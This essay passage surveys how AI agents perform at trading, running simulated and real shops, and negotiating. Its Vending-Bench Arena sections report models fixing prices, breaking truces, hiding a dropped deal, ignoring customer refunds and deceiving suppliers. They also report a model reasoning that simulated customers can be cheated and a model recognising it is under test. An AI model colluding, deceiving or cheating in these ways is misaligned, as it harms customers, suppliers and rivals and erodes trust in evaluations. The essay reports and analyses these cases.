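Developers of machine learning programs can also mislead themselves when they choose which days to check a program on. They keep these days out of its training, but if they pick them at random, each one lies between training days with similar prices. EconoTimes reports in *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* that scores on random days were well above scores on private tests in 26 of 28 runs. The gaps were narrower when programs were trained on earlier days and checked on later ones.

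### Chinese stocks with the names removed

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested ten more powerful models on the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, from January 2024 to April 2026. The models received only prices and trading volumes, with the names and dates disguised. When asked to identify the stock and date, ten models got both right in at most 1.5% of cases, even with five guesses at the stock and some leeway on the date.

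Disguising stock codes matters because a model can trade on the names alone. Given real codes and no other market data, one model bought and sold stocks using information about the companies from its training data, but it kept all its money in cash when the codes were disguised.

Half of the models beat the index, which rose 36.9%. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus did best, with a median return of 85.3% across several runs. But Zhu and colleagues divided each model's average return into the parts due to the general rise in stocks, its exposure to certain investment styles, and its selection of individual stocks. For Qwen3.6-Plus, the general rise contributed 41.8 points, style 29.2 and selection −0.7. Only Claude Opus 4.7 gained anything from selection, and only 0.2 points over more than two years. Kimi-K2.6 lost 77.8 points through selection. The four models with the worst selection also traded the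 most, replacing their portfolios at several times the rate of most of the others.

The strategist Joachim Klement discusses these results in *AI cannot pick stocks* (2026). The title is a reasonable summary of this test, but the models had no company accounts or news, which a human stock picker would want, and the test did not compare them with a human. The researchers also tested older kinds of machine learning program, which they had trained on prices from earlier years. The best of these gained 86.6%, about as much as Qwen3.6-Plus, but its largest fall from a peak was 7.4%, compared with 24.5% for Qwen.

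### JPMorgan's agents

In July 2026 JPMorgan published a backtest of AI agents that shift money between shares and bonds as market conditions change. PYMNTS reports in *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026) that eight agents beat both the bank's older rules and a traditional portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds. 李 writes in *AI基金经理更厉害？* that the best agent earned 0.7 percentage points more a year than the traditional portfolio over 20 simulated years, with lower volatility.

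The agent's lead may be luck, although every risk-averse investor should like a higher return with less volatility if it lasts. If the lead varied by 3 points from year to year, for example, its t-statistic after 20 years would be only about 1.0, while the best of eight independent strategies with no skill would reach about 1.4 on average. This comparison probably overstates the role of luck somewhat, because agents from the same team are unlikely to be independent. JPMorgan itself warned that no agent had traded in a real market and that the results were no reason to think AI can keep beating one. Its strategists were particularly wary of confidence based on testing a system on the same period used to develop it.

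### Live contests

A model trading live cannot already know what prices will do, but live trading produces very little data. Alpha Arena, a contest run by the company Nof1, gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies from October 18 to November 3, 2025. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that Qwen3 Max gained $2,232 and DeepSeek $489, while the other four lost between $3,081 and $6,267. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives different balances for the four losers. On either set of figures, the six models together lost 28% to 30% of their money.

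Had the contest ended a week earlier, two of the six models, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek, would have roughly doubled their money. Qwen3 Max paid $1,654 in fees, equal to nearly three quarters of its final profit. Nof1 acknowledged that the models had a limited choice of actions and received only numerical data, which its founder thinks language models handle badly.

The next season, in which models traded stocks, began in November 2025 with $320,000, according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025). Finviz's *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading* reports that xAI's Grok 4.20 turned $10,000 into about $11,060 and was apparently the only model to make a profit, though this rests on a social media post. The $320,000 would fund 32 accounts of $10,000. If 32 accounts were traded without skill and their returns averaged zero with a standard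 deviation of 5 percentage points, the best would gain about 10% on average.

Neither season included a human trader. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared language models trading simulated money for seven weeks with funds run by two well-known investors, Bill Miller and Cathie Wood. DeepSeek-V3 gained 14.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.7% and GPT-5 lost 1.0%. Miller's fund gained about 10%, Wood's about 8% and the S&P 500 about 4.3%.

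Jiang and colleagues conclude that the experts reasoned more independently than the models. But one model beat both experts, and seven weeks is too short to learn much about any of them. To reach a t-statistic of 2 in that time, an investor would need a yearly ratio of more than 5, ten times that of the good fund described earlier. The results also depend heavily on which weeks are chosen, since Wood's fund lost about two thirds of its value in 2022.

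### Agents that trade for their users

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger record. In February and March 2026, users put their own money into 3,505 accounts, each traded by an agent built on a Qwen model. The agents traded memecoins (cryptocurrencies based on jokes). After 21 days, the median account had about 49 cents left of every dollar, and only 16.2% of accounts had made a profit.

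The designers had deliberately made this market harsh. Each purchase or sale cost 2.3%, so an agent that put its whole account into a coin and sold it at the same price lost about 4.5%. About 15 such round trips would halve the account. An agent that factored in these costs might have made no trades, although presumably few users had signed up for that.

The same company's next system had between 500 and 599 agents, which placed leveraged bets on cryptocurrencies and other assets from June 2026. Most used imaginary money. Barton and colleagues compared the agents with people who traded on the same exchange over the same days. The agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for the people. Over a week, 15% of the agents' accounts made a profit, compared with 53% of the people's.

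The simulation favoured the agents because it charged nothing for holding a position and assumed that orders never moved the price. But Barton and colleagues drew the human traders from the exchange's leaderboard, which may have left out people who did badly and gave up. The gap between the agents and the human traders is therefore hard to interpret, though the agents lost money in any case.

One of the agents' errors is clearer. They typically borrowed enough to multiply their gains and losses by five, whether the market was calm or volatile. Given the hourly volatility that Barton and colleagues measured, a typical day's price move would gain or lose an agent about 8% of its stake in the calmest markets and 43% in the most volatile. Almost any risk-averse investor would have borrowed less in the most volatile markets, because the agents' returns were lowest there despite the extra risk.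 Users were partly to blame, because a slider they set was the main influence on how much their agents borrowed.

### Professional managers

For decades, many hedge funds have traded by rules that a computer carries out with little human intervention. In *Man vs. Machine* (2017), Campbell Harvey and colleagues compared these systematic funds with funds whose managers make the decisions themselves. From 1996 to 2014, the two groups performed similarly after adjustments for volatility and exposure. Harvey and colleagues worked with Man Group, an investment firm that offers both kinds of fund.

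An average can hide exceptional funds. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, which trades by computer, earned about 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees from 1988 to 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). Luck can't plausibly explain those returns, but people designed the system and kept improving it, and the fund limits its size because larger trades would move prices against it.

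In *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information* (2025), Ed deHaan and colleagues trained a program on older data and had it adjust the portfolios of ordinary mutual funds every quarter from 1990 to 2020, using only public information. The adjusted portfolios beat 93% of the managers. On average, the managers had produced $2.8 million of alpha a quarter, and the program added another $17.1 million.

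The backtest is impressive, and the program had not been trained on data from the years it traded. It is evidence that public information contained profits nobody was collecting. Some of those profits would have disappeared if many funds had used the program, because their purchases would have raised the prices of the stocks it selected. The result doesn't show that managers made poor use of what they had, because no manager in 1990 had the same methods or computers.

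People may still know things that such a program misses. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2024), Sean Cao and colleagues found that a program beat most stock analysts at predicting returns. The analysts did better with companies in financial distress and companies whose value lay in things like brands and research. Combining the analysts' forecasts with the program's avoided many of the worst errors.

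### Why not everyone can beat the market

The economist William Sharpe pointed out in 1991 that investors as a group can't beat the market, because they are the market. Suppose investors own $100 billion of shares, which rise by 8%. Index funds hold $40 billion and earn 8%. The other $60 billion belongs to active investors, who pick their own shares. Together they own the rest of the same market, so they also earn 8% before costs. If one earns $40 million more than an 8% return would give, the others together must earn $40 million less. Whatever their skill, if active investors' costs are 1%, they earn 7% on average.

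The economist Lasse Pedersen has since shown that this is not quite exact, because index funds have to trade when companies issue shares or join the index, and active investors can profit from those trades. But the basic point holds for machines as well as people. If everyone gave their savings to the same program, however good, it would earn them roughly the market return.

Agents built on the same model may also rush into the same trades. In the memecoin market, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same coin within an hour, and the last to buy in such a rush pay the highest price.

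Beating the market is therefore a relative measure, and it differs from deciding well. Only some investors can beat the market, but all of them could hold a portfolio that suited them. A worker at a car factory might sensibly avoid car makers' shares, because in a bad year for the industry they could lose their job as well as their savings. If car makers then had a good year, the worker would trail the index without having made a mistake.

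### Households and automated advice

Households are much easier to beat than the index. Brad Barber and Terrance Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, studied 66,465 American households from 1991 to 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year, the average household earned 16.4%, and the households that traded most earned 11.4%. A program that just bought and held an index fund would have beaten the heavy traders by about 6 percentage points a year.

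By September 2026, some Americans were handing their stock portfolios to AI agents, as Hindustan Times reports in *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* (2026). Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026) notes that most people who trade individual stocks lose money or underperform. An agent that can't beat the market could therefore still do better than its owner if it traded less and spread the money more widely.

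Older automated advisers, known as robo-advisers, do roughly that. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi, 2019) studied a tool at an Indian broker that recommended a better balance of stocks. Clients who had held fewer than five stocks became more diversified, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. Those who had held more than ten traded more, but their diversification changed little and their average performance did not improve.

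A simple model explains the difference. Suppose every stock has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 40%, and any two have a correlation of 0.3. For an investor with a $\gamma$ of 2, the certainty equivalent is about −0.5% with three stocks, 2.3% with twelve and 2.8% with thirty. Going from three stocks to thirty adds about 3.4 percentage points a year, but going from twelve to thirty adds only about 0.6. The exact gains depend on $\gamma$, but every risk-averse investor should prefer the more diversified choice, as with the two half-loans earlier, so the adviser doesn't need to know the client's utility function.

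The Indian tool also reduced, but didn't eliminate, common mistakes such as chasing recent trends and the disposition effect, the habit of selling shares that have risen and keeping those that have fallen. Machines can help most reliably with errors like these, because avoiding them doesn't require predicting which stocks will rise.

Later studies in the United States found similar benefits. In *Who Benefits from Robo-Advising?*, Alberto Rossi and Stephen Utkus (2020) studied a large service that combined automated and human advice. Clients moved from individual stocks and expensive funds to cheap index funds, and earned better returns for the risk they took. Inexperienced investors, heavy traders and people with a lot of idle cash gained most. In *Robo Advisers and Access to Wealth Management*, Michael Reher and Stanislav Sokolinski (2024) studied a robo-adviser that cut its minimum deposit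 from $5,000 to $500. More middle-class investors joined, and the researchers estimated that these investors became moderately better off, though the estimate depends on an assumed utility function.

A robo-adviser still has to find out how much risk a client wants, usually from a short questionnaire. It may also serve someone else's interests. In 2022 the broker Charles Schwab paid $187 million to settle charges from the US Securities and Exchange Commission over its robo-adviser, without admitting or denying them. The service charged no advisory fee but kept part of each portfolio in cash, which Schwab's bank lent out at a profit. According to the commission, Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash holdings would leave clients with less money for the same amount of risk.

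## Simulated and real shops run by AI agents

Running a shop takes a wider range of decisions than a robo-adviser makes when it picks from a short list of funds. A shopkeeper has to work out what to sell and where to buy it, then set prices, haggle, pay bills and remember what went wrong in earlier months. Since 2025, several groups have given this whole job to language-model agents, mostly in simulations but sometimes in real shops with real money.

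### A vending machine made of formulas

The best-known simulation comes from Andon Labs, the start-up behind the Stockholm café. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the first version. An agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine with twelve slots. It searches the web for popular products and wholesalers, and emails the wholesalers to ask what they offer. Another language model writes the replies, using real information about each company. If the agent places an order, the goods arrive a few days later. The agent then tells a helper program, which stands in for a person at the machine, to stock it, set the prices and collect the cash.

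Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

A formula determines how much the simulated customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o generated a reference price, a normal level of daily sales, and an elasticity, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The simulation also adjusts sales for the weather, the day of the week and the variety of products on offer, and adds random noise.

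Suppose a drink has a reference price of $2, normal sales of 10 a day and an elasticity of 2. Leaving the adjustments aside, the machine sells $10(3-p)$ bottles a day at a price of $p$ dollars. If each bottle costs $1, the daily profit is

$$10(p-1)(3-p),$$

which is highest at a price of $2, where it comes to $10. Charging $2.20 would reduce it only to $9.60. But if the agent bargains the supplier down to 60 cents, the best price is $1.80 and the profit rises to $14.40. In a world like this, finding a cheap supplier matters much more than finding the perfect price.

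### One person for five hours

Backlund and Petersson tested nine models, usually five times each. For comparison, one person played for five hours through a chat interface with the same tools. Like the models, this person knew nothing about the task beyond the instructions.

| | Average final worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
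| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

The person gained $344 in 67 simulated days, or about $5.13 a day. o3-mini kept selling for an average of 86 days and gained $407, which is at most $4.73 a day, so it finished ahead of the person only because its runs were longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made money faster than the person did. Its runs lasted no more than 222 days, so it gained at least $7.70 a day on average.

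A single run can't show how much people vary, or whether this person was good at the job. The person thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however often they played, which seems plausible given how the models failed. A typical failure began with an email giving a delivery date. The agent tried to fill the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived, and mistook the resulting error for a catastrophe. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku demanded $30,926.50 from a supplier whose goods had arrived, and gave him one second to pay.

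Most people would have checked the storeroom again in the afternoon. Running out of memory doesn't seem to explain the failures. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and a smaller model given more memory did worse.

### A full year

An agent's score in Vending-Bench 2 is the money it has in the bank after a simulated year. The benchmark adds dishonest suppliers, late or missing deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The table gives the highest scores as of late September 2026, taken from the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* and from its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

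| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 |

Each figure is an average of only five or six runs, so small differences mean little. Claude Opus 5 is only $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, and the leaderboard gives Opus 5's figure a margin of error of about $2,100 either way.

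Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, concludes that even the best models reach only a small fraction of skilled human performance. But the $63,000 is a calculation rather than a person's score. Andon Labs also built the simulation, while a newcomer has to spend time and money finding out which products sell and which suppliers are honest. The estimate therefore doesn't show whether a skilled person would earn $63,000, or even more than GPT-6 Astra.

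Newer models don't always do better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It bargained weakly and ordered too little at a time to get wholesale prices. It also suspected that it was taking a test, and remembered from the Vending-Bench paper that every product has an elasticity, a reference price and a normal level of sales. Shopkeepers have no such document about their customers, but it doesn't seem to have helped the model much here.

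### A price floor of $2.15

In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, played against each other in July 2026. They knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which ones. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. (TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives $11,182 as Opus 5's result against rivals, but that is its average from playing alone.)

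All three agents were buying a drink at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell it for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes. If customers bought 90 bottles a day and always chose the cheapest, keeping the agreement would earn each agent $19.50 a day. An agent that undercut the others by a cent would earn $57.60 a day until they noticed.

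Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation and then cut its own price too. It turned down another price floor because the agreement might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. But it also proposed dividing the products among the agents, which the same law can forbid. Across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. It once dropped a deal with Kimi K3 and didn't mention this for a week. The agents could complain to the site's management, but every complaint got the same automatic reply and led to no action.

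In Vending-Bench 2, the agent is instructed to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance after a year. The owner of a real shop would also want to stay out of court, keep suppliers' trust and retain customers into the second year. These are omitted payoffs, as in the bail studies, but here they are missing from the score that the agent acts on.

Suppose a machine swallows a customer's $2, and the customer normally brings in 50 cents of profit a week. A refund pays for itself if it keeps the customer for more than four weeks. With three weeks of the simulation left, it can't pay for itself, however loyal the customer is. Opus 5 reasoned in one run that ignoring refund emails carried no clear penalty, and it refunded customers a total of $8.54 over six Arena runs, according to TechRepublic. Given its objective, this may well have been the right decision. However, Sol refunded $655 and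 still won. That was about $109 a run, or 1.5% of its final balance, so treating customers decently was not expensive.

The agents may also have doubted that the customers were real. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 considers skipping a payment because the customers are part of the simulation anyway. Let $q$ be the probability an agent gives to the customers being real, $h$ the harm it sees in cheating a real one, and $g$ the gain from cheating. The agent will cheat if $qh < g$. With a gain of $3 and a harm equivalent to $100, it will cheat if $q$ is below 0.03. An agent that cares a good deal about honesty could therefore cheat in a test because it believes, correctly, that no real customer will lose anything.

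An agent that is sure the customers are real but hardly cares about them could behave the same way. The difference matters a great deal to anyone thinking of giving the agent a real shop, but the final balance doesn't reveal it. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, argues that nobody has shown that models can reliably tell a simulation from the real world. If he is right, an agent might cheat real customers because it wrongly thinks they are simulated.

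Some models collude more readily than others. In separate simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this wide would still appear about one time in ten. It is less clear whether misbehaving models earn more. Fable 5 finished behind both of its Arena rivals, including GPT-5.5, which never accepted an invitation to collude. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less.

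In four games in September, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 competed without colluding, but all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, Grok 4.7 hid that it had received duplicate shipments, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games.

### Twenty machines and a rule

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of 20 vending machines in factories, offices, shops, homes and colleges for 180 simulated days. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan and can choose from 1,372 products. Orders reach a shared warehouse after about three days, and each visit to refill a machine costs 35 yuan. The simulated customers are more realistic than Vending-Bench's, because Shi and colleagues based them on records of 220,128 real sales. For weeks not used to build the simulation, it came within 0.7% of the total number of items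 sold. But Shi and colleagues chose the customers' sensitivity to price themselves and didn't check it against data.

The researchers compared five models with a conventional program instead of a person. The program estimates demand from the past 30 days, then uses a formula from the 1950s to order stock until the expected profit on one more unit no longer covers the risk of being left with it. It refills the machines weekly and tests small price changes.

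| | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Approximate model cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | $241 |
| Conventional program | 211 | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | $15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | $3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | $19 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | $27 |

(The costs follow from the returns per dollar that Shi and colleagues report.)

Four of the five models did worse than the program, though all of them made money. GPT-6.1 Sol beat it comfortably in all three of its runs but still set some prices badly. With the stock it had, the best prices would have brought in an average of about 30 yuan more per machine per day, or 109,000 yuan over the run, though some of that would have been spent on extra restocking.

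The other models made mistakes that a bored or distracted manager might make. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted almost nothing, but left a typical machine completely empty a quarter of the time. DeepSeek once paid to visit a machine that had earned 5.14 yuan since the previous day's visit, and added four items. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that hadn't sold for weeks, with 2,158 already in the warehouse. GLM tried to send out stock it didn't have, corrected the mistake, and made it again five days later.

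Shi and colleagues also rank the models by profit per dollar spent on running them, which puts DeepSeek first by a wide margin. That ranking is a poor guide for an owner with one set of machines, because GPT-6.1 Sol costs only about $238 (roughly 1,700 yuan) more than DeepSeek and brings in about 175,000 yuan more. DeepSeek would be the better buy only for someone with a fixed AI budget and dozens of sets of machines.

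The cost of running a model matters more when a machine earns little. A run of Vending-Bench 2 uses between 60 and 100 million tokens. At an illustrative average price of $5 per million, 80 million tokens cost $400, which is small compared with GPT-6 Astra's balance of more than $15,000. But if a single real machine made $5 a day, as the human player's did, $400 would be 22% of its profit for the year.

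A final balance can also hide how risky a manager is. *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar simulation in which GLM 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 made almost the same average profit over five runs, at $2,884 and $2,834. But the reported confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about $360 for GLM and $1,600 for Opus, so a risk-averse owner should probably choose GLM. In a version without mishaps, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro ended the year $495 ahead, but its running profit averaged −$10 over the year because it recovered late. A real shop might have closed before recovering if its bank had been unwilling to wait.

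*AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs* (2024) provides a much better human comparison. Hamza Mudassir and colleagues had 344 students and bank executives run a simulated car company, and gave GPT-4o the same task. GPT-4o beat the best people on most measures, but the simulated board dismissed it sooner, after a sudden fall in demand. GPT-4o had planned for growth and kept too little in reserve. It is now an old model, and the study would be worth repeating with a current model running a simulated shop.

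### A shop in Anthropic's lunchroom

For Project Vend in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs opened a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. An agent called Claudius, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves. In about a month, the shop's value fell from around $1,000 to less than $800. According to Anthropic, employees goaded Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Claudius also once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

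Claudius's more ordinary mistakes are better evidence of its ability as a shopkeeper. According to Anthropic's first report on the project, a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could get it free. It also gave employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. If it bought a snack for $2 and priced it at $2.50, the discount would cut the price to about $1.88, and Claudius would lose 12 cents on each sale.

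For the second phase, Anthropic upgraded Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave Claudius better tools for tracking costs and customers, and added a second agent as its chief executive. The business made money in most weeks. Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was making Claudius look up a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price, which usually led to higher prices and longer waits.

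The chief executive helped less. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It was also a Claude model, so it probably shared the weakness it was supposed to correct. Even in the second phase, Claudius was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed price on a later date, until someone pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958.

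A similar kiosk at a newspaper's offices did much worse. It began with $1,000 and also had one agent running it and another acting as chief executive. Futurism reports that it ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

Journalists and AI researchers are unusually difficult customers. Many of them wanted to see what they could make the agent do, and getting something for free, such as a tungsten cube, made a better story than an ordinary purchase. Most people in an ordinary office would just buy what they wanted. But an online shop will have some customers who are just as determined and less friendly, so these losses are relevant to how an agent would do there.

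### A café, a store and fifteen start-ups

*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Andon Labs went from one office vending machine to shops and cafés within a year. There is much less evidence from these businesses than from the simulations. Distill Intelligence, a company that tracks business news, reports sales of 44,000 kronor (roughly $4,700) for the Stockholm café run by Mona, an agent that runs on Gemini. This revenue figure can't show whether Mona runs the café well without the period it covers and the cost of staff, rent, ingredients and the model.

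Distill Intelligence also mentions that Mona lost money on an event in exchange for publicity. This could be a mistake or a sensible investment. If the event lost 2,000 kronor and each new regular customer brings in 400 kronor of profit over a year, it needed to attract more than five regulars who would not have come otherwise to make a profit within a year. A ledger records the loss immediately, but it doesn't record which customers came because of the event.

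The staff decisions at Andon Market, the San Francisco shop that the agent Luna manages, are just as hard to judge. The company can see how the shop does after Luna dismissed the employee who was often late, but not how it would have done if the employee had stayed. Some people also presumably visit both places because an AI manages them, and a human manager in the same building would lose those sales even if their decisions were just as good.

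In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents using more recent models think of their own business ideas, set up websites and try to make as much real profit as they can. Judging by their names, the ventures include letters or calls from Santa, overnight translation and same-day funeral programmes. In early December 2026, the benchmark's page showed that the funeral programme business had made two sales and lost $503, while the Santa business had made four and lost $177.

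None of 15 businesses run by AI agents had made a profit after 77 hours, according to SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), a news digest with machine-written summaries. Each business started with $1,000. Those run by GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89, because the model bought no advertising and sold nothing. Those run by Claude Fable 5.2 brought in $698 in total but lost an average of $203 each.

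Three days is a very short time to judge a company. Almost any new business loses money at first, because the owner has to pay for a website and advertising before the first customer arrives. Over three days, an agent that does nothing will look better than one that invests sensibly, so GPT-6.2 Astra's smaller loss isn't evidence of better judgement. The results do show that current models can't reliably turn $1,000 into a quick profit, but most people couldn't either.

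### Why simulations and shops disagree

The models that did well in Vending-Bench may not do well in a café, because the simulation leaves out several problems that a shopkeeper has to deal with. Its customers respond to price, variety and the weather, but they don't ask questions, such as whether the milk is fresh. When the helper program reports that it has filled a slot, the report is always correct. In a real shop, the agent depends on people to tell it what is on the shelf, and a delivery may be left in the wrong corridor.

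It also takes a long time to learn about demand from a real shop's sales. Suppose a machine sells an average of five bottles a day at $2.50 and four at $3, with daily sales varying as purely random arrivals would. The owner would need to try each price for about 36 days to detect the difference with a t-statistic of 2. Over those ten weeks, the weather will change and a competing machine may open nearby. An experienced shopkeeper can start from what similar drinks sold for elsewhere, and a language model trained on a lot of text about retail may also have a reasonable starting point, but neither can learn much from a few weeks of sales at one site.

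A shop's location can affect its profit more than how well it is managed. Suppose a café makes $4 on each customer and has fixed costs of $400 a day, so it needs 100 customers a day to break even. If a poor manager would attract 50 and an excellent one 80, the excellent manager still loses $80 a day. In a busier street, where the same managers would attract 110 and 170, even the poor one makes a profit. If the excellent manager were an AI in the quiet street and the poor one a human in the busy street, comparing their profits would wrongly suggest that the human runs a café better.

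A fair test would randomly assign similar shops to people and agents, with the same budget, suppliers and staff. It would need many shops. If monthly profits vary by about $300 between office kiosks, the test would need around 144 kiosks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $100 a month. Having a person and an agent take turns running each kiosk would require fewer, since a good location would help both equally. But customers who had persuaded the agent to give them a PlayStation would presumably try the same with the person who took over.

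## Bargaining, pricing and public policy

A shopkeeper haggling with a customer has to guess what the customer will accept. The probabilities in the shopkeeper's expected-utility calculation therefore include beliefs about another decision-maker, who may also be guessing about the shopkeeper.

A seller's best offer depends on how likely the buyer is to accept each price. Suppose a seller could get $18,000 for a used car from a dealer, a buyer could get a similar car for $22,000, and the seller can make one offer. If the buyer would accept $21,000 with probability 0.3 and $20,000 with probability 0.9, the seller's expected gains over the dealer's price are $900 and $1,800, so $20,000 is the better offer. A more eager buyer might accept $21,000 with probability 0.8 and $20,000 for certain. The expected gains are then $2,400 and $2,000, so $21,000 is the better offer.

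Any price between $18,000 and $22,000 leaves the buyer and seller $4,000 better off in total. A higher price within that range only moves money from the buyer to the seller, but if they fail to agree, they lose the whole $4,000. A machine that gets better prices than a person therefore benefits whoever it bargains for, but this comes at someone else's expense unless the machine also reaches more agreements or finds better ones.

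### Instructions to a bargaining agent

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra used the same figures in an experiment with language-model agents. Participants wrote instructions for one agent to buy the car and another to sell it, and could test them as often as they liked. The agents then negotiated with other participants' agents. Each participant's bonus was their average gain across the two roles divided by 1,000, so someone whose agents always split the difference would get $2. Other participants negotiated with each other directly.

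All participants had the same goal, so differences in results should mostly reflect how well they instructed their agents. Many negotiations ended in an even split or no deal. The text of the instructions explained about 63% of the variation in outcomes, and the participants' characteristics about 17%. Outcomes varied at least as much between agents as between people, and better models made little difference. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), the links between outcomes and traits such as gender were sometimes the reverse of those in human negotiations, so bargaining well and instructing a machine to bargain well may be different skills.

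In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 employees after a short interview with each one. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In other runs, Anthropic randomly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

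The two results may be compatible. Imas and colleagues' participants wrote detailed strategies for one known problem, while Anthropic looked at a single aspect of much looser instructions. Anthropic's employees also hardly noticed the difference between models. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. One agent judged its owner's taste correctly but bought a snowboard identical to one the owner already had, and the second is presumably worth much less to them than the first.

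Patience is another thing a principal can specify. In a standard model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two sides take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and each values money one round later at a fraction $\delta$ of its value now. If both know everything about the game, the side that proposes first gets a share of

$$\frac{1-\delta_2}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}.$$

If both sides have a $\delta$ of 0.9, the first side gets about 53%. If the second side's $\delta$ is only 0.8, the first side gets 71%.

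Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations in which agents bargained over a supply contract and only the buyer knew the demand for the goods. The patience levels stated in the prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in the agents' shares that the design could explain. A company can tell its agent to act more patient than the company is, but if both sides do this, the advantage cancels out and they may just take longer to agree. The agents averaged about three rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution, and the delay lost them 21% to 34% of the possible gains.

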